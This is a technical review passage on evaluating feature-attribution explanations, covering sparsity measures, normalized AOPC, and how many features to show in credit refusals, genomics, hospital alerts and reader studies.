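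In *Explanation Space*, Rezaei and Liu (2024) objected to entropy for a related reason. They explained a network's decision about an electrical device by time step and by frequency. The time-step map looked much sparser, but it had the higher entropy (3.50 against 3.35) because it was twice as long and contained many tiny scores that added up. This effect can be large. If one feature has half of the weight and 1,000 others share the rest equally, the effective number is 63. Rezaei and Liu proposed a measure that closely resembles the area for mass around zero. Both measures depend on the largest attribution score, so a single outlier can make any map look sparse.

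The Gini index also depends on how negative scores are handled. For the scores (0.5, −0.5, 0, 0.2), it is 0.38 with absolute values and 0.61 with negative scores set to zero. Such choices may help explain why *H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026) reports an average Gini index of 0.81 for integrated gradients on ResNet101, while *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) reports 0.70.

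### A concentrated map can be wrong

If someone shuffles the pixels of a saliency map at random, its Gini index and entropy stay exactly the same. Neither measure depends on where the weight is, and the same goes for the count and for mass around zero. (MST-C, the compactness score, does depend on location, but not on whether the location is right.)

Myana and colleagues, who make this point about shuffling, compared six attribution methods on six image networks. Their own method, ERIG, follows the path from the baseline to the input, as integrated gradients does. At each step it divides the change in output among the features with the weights

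wᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σ exp(gⱼ²/τ)

where gᵢ is the gradient for feature i. A small τ concentrates the weight on a few features and a large τ spreads it out, so the sparsity of the map partly reflects a setting the user chose. An older method, IDGI, uses weights proportional to gᵢ². The table gives results for one of the networks, a vision transformer.

| Method | Gini index | Overlap with the object | Deletion score (lower is better) |
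|---|---|---|---|
| IDGI | 0.93 | 0.007 | 0.49 |
| ERIG | 0.84 | 0.120 | 0.49 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.70 | 0.054 | 0.65 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.65 | 0.115 | 0.80 |

IDGI had the highest Gini index on five of the six networks and the lowest overlap with the object on all six. Myana and colleagues conclude that it concentrates its scores on a few irregularities in the gradient. The overlap figures are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because Myana and colleagues computed them by rescaling each map and keeping only the pixels above a series of cut-offs. A map with a few enormous scores keeps almost no pixels, so its overlap would be tiny even if all of them lay on the object. IDGI also matched ERIG on the deletion score, which tests the network directly.

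Results from Mehrotra and colleagues show more clearly that sparsity alone does not indicate how faithful a method is. They measured faithfulness with ROAD, a test that replaces the highest-scored pixels with noisy averages of their neighbours and records how far accuracy falls. Higher ROAD scores are better. On bird photographs with the network VGG16, the method Archipelago was sparser than integrated gradients (Gini index 0.92 against 0.67) but much less faithful (ROAD score 0.06 against 0.61). On ImageNet photographs with the same architecture, Archipelago was again sparser (0.91 against 0.71) but also more faithful (0.27 against 0.13).

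Rezaei and Liu ran into the same problem with LIME, which marked only a few features on most of their datasets. When they removed everything LIME had marked in recordings of spoken digits, none of a ResNet's predictions changed. They therefore left out a method's sparsity when removing its marked features changed fewer than half of the predictions. This is a sensible precaution, although maps that mark nearly everything pass the test most easily.

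The Gini index also doesn't rank networks consistently across attribution methods. In Mehrotra and colleagues' ImageNet results, integrated gradients gave 0.81 for ResNet101 and 0.63 for MobileNet, which would suggest that ResNet101 concentrates on fewer pixels. A method called MoXI gave 0.87 for ResNet101 and 0.96 for MobileNet, which suggests the opposite.

The measures also agree only moderately with each other. In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) applied 13 attribution methods to four networks that process documents. Three complexity scores computed from the attribution map alone had pairwise rank correlations of about 0.54 to 0.66. A fourth, effective complexity, which requires running the network, had almost no correlation with the others.

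For these reasons, sparsity works better as one criterion among several. In *False Sense of Security*, Drichel and Meyer (2023) considered twenty methods for explaining detectors of malware-generated domain names and selected five based on fidelity, sparsity, stability and efficiency. All five indicated that the detectors treated the prefix "www." as a sign of a harmless name. Drichel and Meyer tested this by adding the prefix to malicious names that the detectors had caught, and the detectors then classified 74% of them as harmless.

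### Scores based on removing features

The area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, averages the fall in output as features disappear one at a time. For an input x with N features,

AOPC = (1/N) Σ [f(x) − f(x without the first i features)]

where i runs from 1 to N. The order of removal determines what the score tests.

- Comprehensiveness removes the highest-ranked features first. A high value is good, because it means that the top features mattered.
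- Sufficiency removes the lowest-ranked features first. A low value is good, because it means that the top features were enough to maintain the output.

Image researchers more often use the deletion and insertion scores. Deletion removes pixels in the same order as comprehensiveness but averages the remaining output, so lower is better. Insertion starts from a baseline image and adds the highest-scored pixels first, so higher is better. With the same baseline, insertion and sufficiency test the same sets of features, since adding the top three of ten pixels to a blank image gives the same picture as removing the bottom seven from the full one.

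Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, showed with two linear networks that these scores depend on the network as well as on the attribution:

f₁ = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄

f₂ = 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄

At the input (1, 1, 1, 1), both networks output 1. With a baseline of zero, their exact attributions are the spread-out and concentrated ones from the start of this section. Removing features one at a time, largest contribution first, lowers f₁ by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. For f₂ the drops are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.90. Sufficiency is 0.50 for f₁ and 0.35 for f₂. The second network does better on both scores, although both attributions are exact.

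A short calculation, which is not in the paper, shows that the difference is entirely one of sparsity. In a linear network, the contribution of a removed feature is missing at every later step too. Comprehensiveness therefore counts the largest contribution N times and the smallest once, while sufficiency does the reverse. If the contributions are non-negative and add up to 1, subtracting one score from the other gives

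comprehensiveness − sufficiency = (1/N) Σ (2i − N − 1) vᵢ

which is the Gini index. The differences are indeed 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25 and 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55. The sum of the two scores is always (N + 1)/N, here 1.25. For a perfect attribution of such a network, comprehensiveness and sufficiency therefore depend only on the Gini index and the number of features.

### Redundant and combined features

Two networks can use the same number of features and still differ in the scores available to them. Edin and colleagues' next pair of networks illustrates this:

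f₃ = 0.7(x₁ or x₂) + 0.3(x₃ or x₄)

f₄ = 0.7(x₁ and x₂) + 0.3(x₃ and x₄)

At (1, 1, 1, 1), both networks have the Shapley values (0.35, 0.35, 0.15, 0.15), and therefore the same Gini index, 0.20. In the OR network, removing one feature never changes the output, because its partner remains. The most damaging order removes x₁ and x₂ first, and the cumulative drops in output are 0, 0.7, 0.7 and 1.0. Their average, 0.60, is the highest comprehensiveness any attribution can reach. In the AND network, removing x₁ lowers the output by 0.7 and then removing x₃ lowers it by the remaining 0.3, so the maximum is 0.925.

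The lowest possible AOPC also differs. In the OR network, one feature from each pair can be removed without lowering the output, and the minimum is 0.325. In the AND network, the first removal lowers the output by at least 0.3, and the minimum is 0.65. Every attribution of the AND network therefore has higher comprehensiveness than the best possible attribution of the OR network.

### Twelve language models

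Edin and colleagues tested whether trained networks differ in this way, using twelve public language models built on BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa or GPT-2. Each model classified texts, such as film reviews or news reports. To remove a word, the researchers replaced it with the mask token, or with the end-of-text token for GPT-2, which has no mask token.

They found the limits for each of 339 short Yelp reviews by trying every order of removal. The upper limit averaged about 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on film reviews and about 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp reviews. An AOPC of 0.25 would be close to the best possible result for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model.

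They then rescaled the scores to these limits and checked how the rankings changed, using eight attribution methods and longer texts from five datasets. The table shows Kendall's τ between the rankings before and after rescaling.

| Dataset | Networks, comprehensiveness | Networks, sufficiency | Methods, comprehensiveness | Methods, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
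| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

If there are no ties, a τ of 0.47 means that about a quarter of all pairs of networks changed order, and a τ of 0.25 means that more than a third did. The order of the attribution methods within a network changed much less, so someone choosing a method for only one network can usually skip the correction.

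Edin and colleagues found eleven earlier studies at leading venues that compared uncorrected scores across networks. Several proposed training methods or network designs to make explanations more faithful. Their conclusions could still be right, but a training method that only made a network rely on fewer words would have improved the scores in the same way.

The correction made more difference on short texts than on long ones. Edin and colleagues suspect that networks use only a small part of a long text, so most removals change nothing and push every network's score towards the same value. A simple case supports this. If a linear network divides its output equally among m of N features, its highest possible AOPC is

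1 − (m − 1)/(2N)

With 100 features, this average is 0.98 for a network that uses five of them and 0.855 for one that uses thirty. With 1,000 features, the averages are 0.998 and 0.986, which are nearly equal even though the networks still use five and thirty features.

### Normalizing the score

Edin and colleagues' normalized AOPC places each score between the limits for that network and input:

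normalized AOPC = (AOPC − lower limit) / (upper limit − lower limit)

The best comprehensiveness is now 1 and the best sufficiency is 0. Both linear networks get these values with their exact attributions, so f₂ no longer has an advantage.

Finding the limits takes the most computation. Twelve features can be removed in about 479 million different orders. The network's output depends only on which features are missing, not on the order in which they were removed, so an exact search that stores its results needs just 2¹² = 4,096 runs of the network. Even that search is impossible for a text of a hundred words.

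For longer inputs, Edin and colleagues use two beam searches, one to find the upper limit and one to find the lower. Both try every remaining feature as the next removal at each step. The first keeps the B orders with the largest total fall in output, and the second keeps those with the lowest. Each search takes on the order of BN² model runs for N features.

A beam size of five was enough on four of the five datasets. At that size, a text of 100 features took about a minute on one A100 GPU, and a text of 512 tokens about ten minutes. The news dataset AG-News needed a beam size of 1,000, even though its texts were fairly short. Edin and colleagues suspect that the networks trained on it depend on combinations of words, which a narrow search can miss. They suggest starting with a beam size of one and doubling it until the limits stay almost the same twice in a row. The limits don't depend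 on the attribution, so one search is enough for every method tested on the same network and input.

### What normalization leaves unsolved

Normalizing gives every network the same best and worst score, but a random ranking can still score differently from one network to another. The four toy networks show how much that score can vary. The ranking is by Shapley values, and the last three columns are calculations that are not in the paper.

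| Network | Range of AOPC | Normalized comprehensiveness | Normalized sufficiency | Average for a random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁, spread-out sum | 0.50–0.75 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| f₂, concentrated sum | 0.35–0.90 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| f₃, OR | 0.325–0.60 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| f₄, AND | 0.65–0.925 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.67 |

On the AND network, a random ranking scores 0.67, which is twice its score on the OR network and nearly as high as the Shapley ranking's 0.73. The Shapley ranking misses the maximum because it removes x₁ and x₂ first, and removing x₂ has no further effect once x₁ is gone. On both networks, no single ranking can achieve both the best comprehensiveness and the best sufficiency, because the two scores require different orders.

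This makes it hard to interpret differences that remain after normalization. On the longer Yelp reviews, the best attribution method, DecompX, had a normalized comprehensiveness of 0.75 for a BERT model and 0.44 for a RoBERTa model, both trained on film reviews. Edin and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa fits the assumptions of current attribution methods less well. RoBERTa could also combine words in a way that leaves less room for scores above chance, or below it. Scoring a random ranking for each network would help separate these explanations.

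The correction is also unstable for networks that spread their decisions evenly across features. If four features contribute 0.25 each, every order gives an AOPC of 0.625, so the normalized score is zero divided by zero. With contributions of 0.26, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.24, the possible AOPCs span only 0.015, and a trivial ranking mistake can change the normalized score substantially. In a linear network with non-negative contributions that add up to 1, this span equals the Gini index, so the least sparse networks have the least reliable normalized scores.

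A beam that is too narrow causes a different error by underestimating the upper limit or overestimating the lower one, which can push a normalized score above 1. Networks that depend on combinations of features are probably the most affected. The search for the upper limit is also subject to missingness bias, because it picks the removals that change the output most, whatever the reason.

### How a map's sparsity affects other scores

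Some other removal-based scores count how many features must be removed before the prediction changes, and Edin and colleagues expect these to favour networks that use few features too. Limiting the number of removals can increase this bias. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain*, mask at most 15% of the pixels, which reduces one source of error by keeping the image closer to the training data. But for the two linear networks that divide their output equally among five and thirty of 100 features, stopping after fifteen removals changes the perfect scores from 0.98 and 0.855 to 0.87 and 0.27, which greatly increases the sparser network's advantage.

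Even on a single network, the sparsity of a map can have a significant effect on its score, as Vandersmissen and Oramas (2024) found in *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations* when they compared eight attribution methods on ImageNet. For example, one of their scores, average drop, multiplies each pixel by its attribution score and records the percentage of confidence the network loses. If every pixel has a score of 1, the image doesn't change and the drop is a perfect 0%. A map with only a few high scores turns nearly the whole image black, however well those pixels were chosen.

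| Method (ResNet-50) | Average drop (lower is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | ROAD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 96.9% | 0.059 | 0.500 | 0.292 |
| Grad-CAM | 15.0% | 0.169 | 0.616 | 0.201 |
| RISE | 14.0% | 0.134 | 0.642 | 0.170 |

RISE averages many random masks and, like Grad-CAM, gives smooth maps, while integrated gradients gives scattered points. Integrated gradients ranked first of eight methods on deletion and seventh on the other three scores. (In this version of ROAD, unlike Mehrotra and colleagues', lower values are better.) Deletion and ROAD remove the same pixels and differ only in how they replace them. Deletion fills them with a uniform value, which speckles the image when the pixels are scattered. ROAD estimates them from their neighbours, which is easy for isolated pixels and hard for a large patch.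 Some of integrated gradients' success on deletion may therefore come from the speckle. A comparison of two networks would have the same problem if one tends to produce more scattered maps.

Gevaert and colleagues found across eight datasets that different scores seem to measure different properties, and that results from one dataset don't necessarily carry over to another. They recommend recomputing the scores for each use. Faithful explanations on photographs are therefore weak evidence that an architecture will explain medical scans faithfully.

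### Comparing two architectures

No published comparison controls for all of these effects, but the evidence supports the following procedure.

1. Train several copies of each architecture on the same data, to similar accuracy. Use only inputs that all the copies classify correctly, since misclassified images tend to need larger sufficient sets.
2. Divide the input into the same units for both networks, such as words or 16 × 16 patches, and add up the attribution scores within each unit. Saifullah and colleagues did this because methods that remove whole groups of features otherwise look simpler than methods that score every pixel.
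3. Choose a removal method that both architectures can accept. Saifullah and colleagues replaced random groups of features, from 10% to 80% of the total, and picked the baseline that reduced accuracy least. A blur could pass this test because it leaves usable evidence in place, so it is safer to repeat the comparison with a second baseline.
4. Measure the spread of the decision without an attribution, for instance by the size of the smallest sets of patches that preserve 90% of the confidence.
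5. Apply at least two attribution methods to both networks, and calculate the Gini index and the effective number of features for each.
6. Calculate comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the upper and lower limits, and the average for random rankings. Widen the beam until the limits stop changing for both networks.
7. Compare the networks input by input, and check whether the difference between architectures is larger than the difference between copies of the same one.

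Steps 4 to 6 together can distinguish explanations that any one of them would leave open.

| Result | Most likely reading |
|---|---|
| One network needs larger sufficient sets and has a lower Gini index with every method | It spreads its decision more widely |
| The sufficient sets are equal, but one network has a lower Gini index | Its maps are noisier, or it uses more features than it needs |
| The Gini index favours a different network with each method | The attribution methods cause the difference |
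| Comprehensiveness differs, but is equally far above chance after normalization | The networks' limits differ, and the attributions are about equally good |

A paper that compares networks should report enough for a reader to repeat these checks:

- the accuracy of each network, the number of trained copies, and how many inputs the comparison left out;
- the unit that counts as one feature, and the number of units per input;
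- the baseline, and the results with at least one alternative;
- how the authors treated negative scores, and whether they rescaled the map before measuring sparsity;
- the Gini index and the effective number of features, for each attribution method separately;
- comprehensiveness and sufficiency before and after normalization, with the limits and the random average beside them;
- the share of features removed, the number removed at each step, and the width of the beam;
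- the variation between inputs and between copies, as well as the averages.

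## Choosing how many features to show for a given use

A list of features can leave out something the reader needs, or be so long that the reader never reaches the important ones. Which mistake does more harm depends on the use. A person refused a loan needs a few reasons to act on, while a geneticist may be willing to follow up several false leads to find one new gene.

### Reasons for refusing credit

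The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant its specific reasons or tell them they have a right to those reasons. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, these notices make lending decisions more transparent and help protect applicants against discrimination.

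As of August 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of the requirement, *Comment for 1002.9*, sets no fixed number of reasons, though the agency considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant. Lenders that use a credit-scoring system must also disclose every factor that was a principal reason, even if the applicant may not see how it relates to creditworthiness. A lender therefore can't use the guidance about four reasons to justify leaving out a fifth principal reason.

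The two principles conflict when a refusal has many causes of similar size. Suppose an applicant scores 40 points below average because ten factors are each 4 points low. Any four of them explain only 40% of the shortfall, and they are no more "principal" than the other six. The comments don't specify how large a factor must be to count as a principal reason.

If a lender leaves out a reason for refusing credit, the applicant can be refused again for the same reason. The banking site BankersOnline warns lenders that applicants are likely to assume an unmentioned weakness wasn't a weakness, although it too advises listing no more than four reasons. Listing an unnecessary reason usually does less harm, but the applicant may waste effort on something that hardly affected the score.

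The choice of reasons also depends on the baseline. The CFPB accepts two methods that compare the applicant's points for each factor with an average. One uses the average for applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark, and the other uses the average for all applicants. Suppose an applicant is below the first average by 10 points on payment history, 7 on length of residence and 3 on income, and below the second by 14, 8 and 15 points, respectively. A letter with two reasons would name payment history and length of residence under the first method, but income and payment history under the second. Two lenders with the same scoring system could therefore both comply while giving the same applicant different reasons.

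### How few changes would flip the decision

An applicant may care more about how few changes would have led to approval than about every factor in the score. *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measures this with the Sparse Explanation Value (SEV). SEV compares the applicant with a reference, such as the population average or median for each feature, and has two main versions.

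- SEV⁺ starts from the reference and counts the fewest features that must take the applicant's values for the model to refuse. It is the size of a smallest sufficient set.
- SEV⁻ starts from the applicant and counts the fewest features that must take the reference values for the model to approve.

In their example, the reference person has a mortgage, a bachelor's degree and a loan request of $5,000–10,000. The applicant rents, left education after high school and wants more than $10,000. Changing only the loan size makes the reference person high-risk, so SEV⁺ is 1. Making the applicant low-risk takes two changes, a smaller loan and either the mortgage or the degree, so SEV⁻ is 2.

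These results imply that the model predicts high risk if the loan is large, or if the applicant both rents and has no degree. A letter that gave only the SEV⁺ explanation, "loan amount", would be true, but an applicant who then asked for a smaller loan would be refused again. SEV⁻ is more useful for someone planning a new application.

A breadth-first search finds these sets by trying all single features, then all pairs, and so on. With twenty features, testing every set of up to three takes at most 1,350 runs of the model. Sun and colleagues found that many common models already have low SEVs, even when they use many features overall. However, a low SEV doesn't show that the other features had no effect. For example, a missing credit history can outweigh several points in an applicant's favour that the model also used.

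A restricted version of SEV⁻ leaves chosen features out of the search. A bank might exclude age because nobody can change it. That makes sense for advice on reapplying but could break the disclosure rule, because US law allows some credit-scoring systems to consider age and requires the lender to disclose it if it was a principal reason for a refusal.

### Searching for genetic variants

In genomics, overlooking a relevant variant can mean missing a clue to a disease, while including an irrelevant one leads to an unnecessary follow-up study. Reynolds and Pan (2025), in *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics*, measured both kinds of error. They trained networks to predict height from more than 500,000 genetic variants in about 300,000 participants of UK Biobank, a large British health database.

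For the recall test, Reynolds and Pan added 400 artificial variants correlated with height, 100 for each of four patterns. A person carries zero, one or two copies of a variant. Each copy of an additive variant has the same effect. One copy of a dominant variant has the full effect, while a recessive variant has an effect only in people with two copies. Epistatic variants come in pairs that are related to height only in combination.

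All the variants were ranked by their absolute attribution scores, averaged over about 33,000 people. The table gives the recall of the planted variants. For comparison, it includes a genome-wide association study (GWAS), which tests each variant separately with a linear model.

| Pattern | Gradient, top 1% | Integrated gradients, top 1% | Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad, top 1% | GWAS, top 1% | Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad, top 10% |
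|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Dominant | 0.99 | 0.39 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Recessive | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.56 |
| Epistatic | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.34 |

The paper's most prominent figures, 0.16 for recall and 0.06 for precision, are average gains from SmoothGrad in the top 1%. Overall recall there ranged from 0.40 to 0.61, depending on the method. The top 1% contained 5,530 variants, enough to include all 400 planted ones, and a random ranking would have had a recall of 0.01.

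The recessive variants may have scored low partly because the planted variants were fairly rare. At most 4% of people would have two copies of any one of them, so averaging over everyone dilutes the effect. The baseline probably lowered the scores further. It was the most common genotype, which for these variants is zero copies, and integrated gradients gives a feature at its baseline a score of zero. A variant therefore scores zero in everyone who doesn't carry it, which for the dominant variants was 86–90% of people. SmoothGrad's noise moves the input away from the baseline, which may be why it improved the results for integrated gradients. Reynolds and Pan attribute the improvement to steadier gradients, but the baseline would also explain why SmoothGrad hardly changed the results for the plain gradient, which uses no baseline.

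The network may also have failed to learn the recessive and epistatic variants. Reynolds and Pan didn't test for this, but they could have shuffled the planted variants of one type between people to see whether the predictions got worse.

To estimate precision, they trained another network on the real variants plus an equal number of decoys, made by shuffling genotypes between people. If uninformative real variants rank high as often as decoys do, then

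precision ≈ 1 − (decoys in the list / real variants in the list)

With plain gradients, precision was 0.92 in the top 1%, 0.51 in the top 10% and 0.36 in the top 20%. These averages overstate the precision among the variants added by extending the list. By the same figures, the top 10% contains about 78,300 real variants, of which 39,500 are associated with height, and the top 20% contains 142,300, of which 50,600 are. So only about one in six of the added variants is associated with height, and extending the list makes sense only if finding one more associated variant is worth about six follow-ups.

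A variant that doesn't affect height can still be correlated with it, because people tend to inherit neighbouring variants together and one of its neighbours may affect height. *Transformer models in genomics*, a review, warns that attributions are sensitive to such correlated inputs. Shuffled decoys don't reproduce this problem, because shuffling removes any correlation with height.

In genomics, recall can be very low simply because the list is short. In *A Reproducible and Unified Benchmark of Deep Learning Feature Selection*, Meng, Sun and colleagues simulated up to 500 causal genes among 26,000 and measured recall in lists as short as 0.1% of the genes. A list that short has 26 entries, so its recall can't exceed 0.052 when there are 500 causal genes. With 350,000 genetic variants, they left out occlusion and LIME because the computation was infeasible.

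Few genomic studies provide the numbers needed to choose a cut-off. *Position* (Zhou, Huang and Li, 2026) reports that the vast majority rely on a single interpretation method and present only isolated successes.

### Faults in a network and alarms in a hospital

An engineer looking for spurious cues also needs high recall, because a cue missing from the list stays in the network. For example, an attacker could exploit the malware detectors that trusted the prefix "www." by adding that prefix. Listing an unnecessary feature does less harm, since the engineer can often rule it out by changing it and rerunning the network.

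Leaving a feature out of an explanation may hide the only sign that something is wrong. In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025), participants had to decide when to ignore a digital assistant's suggestions. Some explanations cited rush-hour traffic, which was irrelevant to the task, and participants were meant to reject those suggestions. If the display had dropped that feature to save space, the bad suggestions would have looked sound.

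In a hospital, showing too few features or too many can be a serious mistake. Suppose a network uses a fast heart rate, falling blood pressure and a low oxygen reading from a loose sensor to predict that a patient is deteriorating. If the screen shows only heart rate and blood pressure, the nurse has no reason to check the sensor. If it shows forty readings, the nurse may not notice the oxygen reading in time.

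Evidence from clinical use mostly concerns the risk of showing too much. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) compared levels of explanation in breast cancer care, from none to increasingly detailed. It concludes that clear, concise explanations limited to relevant information have the most potential to reduce mental load, and that excessive detail can add to it. This supports removing irrelevant features, but doesn't show how often clinicians make a worse decision because a relevant one is missing.

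### Experiments with readers

Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, tested whether the best explanation depends on the task. They recruited 287 people online and analysed responses from the 156 who passed comprehension checks. Participants made decisions about imaginary aliens, so they couldn't use prior knowledge. Each saw one of four kinds of attribution: as faithful as possible, sparse, robust (similar for similar inputs), or both sparse and robust. After ten training examples, they answered thirty test questions.

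| Task | Result over all participants |
|---|---|
| Decide whether a doctor used a forbidden trait | Faithful lists beat all three alternatives |
| Predict the effect of changing one measurement | Robust lists beat sparse ones; other differences were not significant |
| Predict the diagnosis | Faithful lists beat those that were both sparse and robust |
| Predict the diagnosis under time pressure | No significant differences |

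The forbidden-trait result is the clearest evidence for using long lists in audits. The trait's influence was often small, so a sparse list could give it a score of zero even when the doctor had used it. One participant noticed that the score was zero in examples marked as violations and stopped trusting the explanation.

The evidence for short lists was weaker. In the study by Nofshin and colleagues, sparse lists beat faithful ones under time pressure only among the better-scoring half of each group. The groups had a median of ten people, so this comparison involved about five on each side, selected after the fact by their results. The diagnosis task also used a function that a one-feature explanation could describe faithfully, so shortening the list made it almost no less faithful. The full lists for that function had only four entries, so the result is weak evidence of how people would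 cope with fifty.

Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, expected a medium amount of information to work best. They gave 17 people song recommendations with explanations on paper that varied in soundness (how truthfully each part described the system) and completeness (how much of the system they covered). People who received the most sound and complete explanations had three of the four highest scores for understanding, while most of the medium group scored near the bottom.

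The study's least sound explanation is the closest to a very short feature list, because it gave just one song feature, such as loudness, as the reason for a choice. The participants who saw it also received the most complete information about the rest of the system. They thought the explanations were well worth the effort but gave the three lowest ratings for trust, and one couldn't understand why the system kept returning to loudness. However, participants who saw the more detailed song explanations expressed about twice as much uncertainty and looked less often at the overview of how the system worked.

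These results are suggestive at best because each group had only four or five people. Kulesza and colleagues also varied several kinds of information together, so the benefit of completeness may have come more from the overview than from extra features.

A larger experiment found that adding explanations didn't make a task more mentally demanding. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), 213 people worked on an optimisation task first without explanations and then with one of three formats. Mental demand fell with all three formats, and overall task load didn't differ significantly between them. For explanations written as rules, mental demand fell from 64.1 to 59.4 on a 100-point scale. Practice may account for some of the drop, since the explanations came second.

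This result may not contradict the warning from breast cancer care about excessive detail, because the optimisation study compared formats and its explanations may all have been short enough to read comfortably. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) summarises earlier evidence on the number of items from Ramaswamy and colleagues. Their participants were most accurate with at most 8 concepts per explanation, the largest group preferred fewer than 16, and the recommended maximum was 32. A concept is a recognisable property of an image, so these limits needn't apply to pixels or sensor readings.

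### Why short lists mislead and long lists go unread

When a decision depends on many features, a short list can mislead even if every entry is accurate. If twenty features contribute equally, a list of four accounts for 20% of the output. The reader may think these four determined the output, although the network might have reached the same decision without them.

People readily draw conclusions that an explanation doesn't support. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, asked 200 people to judge statements about four kinds of explanation. Some statements followed from the explanation, and others concerned things it didn't cover. Feature importance explanations were among the easiest to understand, but also among those people most often read too much into. People who did this tended to be overconfident.

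Lists of changes cause a similar mistake. In the user study for *Explanation Navigator* (2026), seven participants assumed that the smallest change that would flip a prediction contained the features that mattered most to the original prediction. In the loan example, someone could assume that loan amount and housing mattered most, even though changing loan amount and education would have worked equally well.

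The argument against long lists is that including a feature doesn't help if nobody reads it. Kulesza and colleagues gave every participant a complete list of the song features that a music recommender could use, but every participant assumed at some point that it used something else, such as the singer's tone of voice. One had read the list several times and still asked whether the system considered lyrics. Kulesza and colleagues also cite earlier work in which people who couldn't influence a system had very little interest in any explanation.

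Both arguments can be right because they concern different readers. An auditor is paid to read the whole list and can search it for one variable, but a loan applicant would find reading and searching it harder.

### Compromises between short and full lists

One remedy is to state next to a short list how much of the decision it covers. Adding up attribution scores isn't enough, since the OR and AND networks have the same Shapley values. Two numbers obtained by running the network are more informative: the share of the output that remains when only the listed features are present, and the share that is lost when only those features are removed.

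| Network | Output kept by one feature alone | Output lost by removing it |
|---|---|---|
| OR | 100% | 0% |
| AND | 0% | 100% |
| Equal sum | 50% | 50% |

The OR result shows that something else would have been enough, and the AND result that the list is incomplete. Both numbers depend on the baseline.

A second option is to reveal features in steps, so a screen might show four features and offer the rest on request. Kulesza and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement, in which people start with a concrete explanation and open more general ones as needed. Revealing features in steps helps only readers who open the rest. If four of twenty relevant features are on the first screen and half of the readers open the complete list, readers see 60% of the relevant features on average. An audit should therefore show the full list by default.

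Grouping features shortens a list without dropping anything. Twenty sensor readings might become "breathing", "circulation" and "temperature". But a group can hide the feature that matters. "Personal details", for example, could hide a postcode that the model isn't allowed to use. US credit rules also limit how broad a reason can be. The CFPB doesn't accept "we used your credit report" as a specific reason if the actual cause was unpaid debts. Readers should therefore be able to expand a group to see its members, and any feature that could be unacceptable should have its own score.

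When several short lists are equally good, the display can show more than one. The applicant in the loan example could see that a smaller loan has to be combined with either a mortgage or a degree, and choose the more realistic option. Showing several lists also makes readers less likely to mistake one sufficient list for the only explanation. However, the number of lists can grow quickly, and enough short lists are as hard to read as one long list.

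Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, propose pairing explanations so that one supplies what the other leaves out. For instance, a list of possible changes could appear beside an importance ranking so that readers don't have to guess the ranking from the changes.

### Working out a cut-off

Suppose a network uses twenty of 100 features, and tests on planted data suggest that an attribution ranks them as follows: five in the top 5, three more by rank 10, four more by rank 20, four more by rank 40 and the last four by rank 100. Let reading one item cost 1 unit and missing one relevant feature cost M units. Then

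total cost = items read + M × relevant features missed

M could be 1.5 for an explanation given to a loan applicant, because most of the smaller factors wouldn't change what the applicant does next. It could be 20 for an auditor, since any missed feature might be one the model isn't allowed to use.

| Items shown | Relevant features found | Recall | Applicant's cost | Auditor's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
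| 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 400 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.25 | 27.5 | 305 |
| 10 | 8 | 0.40 | 28 | 250 |
| 20 | 12 | 0.60 | 32 | 180 |
| 40 | 16 | 0.80 | 46 | 120 |
| 100 | 20 | 1.00 | 100 | 100 |

Of these lengths, five features is best for the applicant and all 100 is best for the auditor, even though the network and the attribution are the same. Adding a block of features helps only when more than 1/M of them are relevant. The applicant's threshold is 67%, so the features ranked 6 to 10, of which 60% are relevant, are not worth adding. The auditor's threshold is 5%, so even the last sixty features, of which 7% are relevant, are worth adding.

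The best list length for auditors changes if they might not read a long list. Suppose they always read a list of 40 items, but some give up on a list of 100 without finding anything, at a cost of 400. If 70% read the longer list, its average cost is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 400 = 190, compared with 120 for the shorter one. The longer list is better only if more than about 93% of auditors would read it. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) gives a simulated reader a related cost and examines how many of a wine's six attributes the reader uses as the cost of its time varies.

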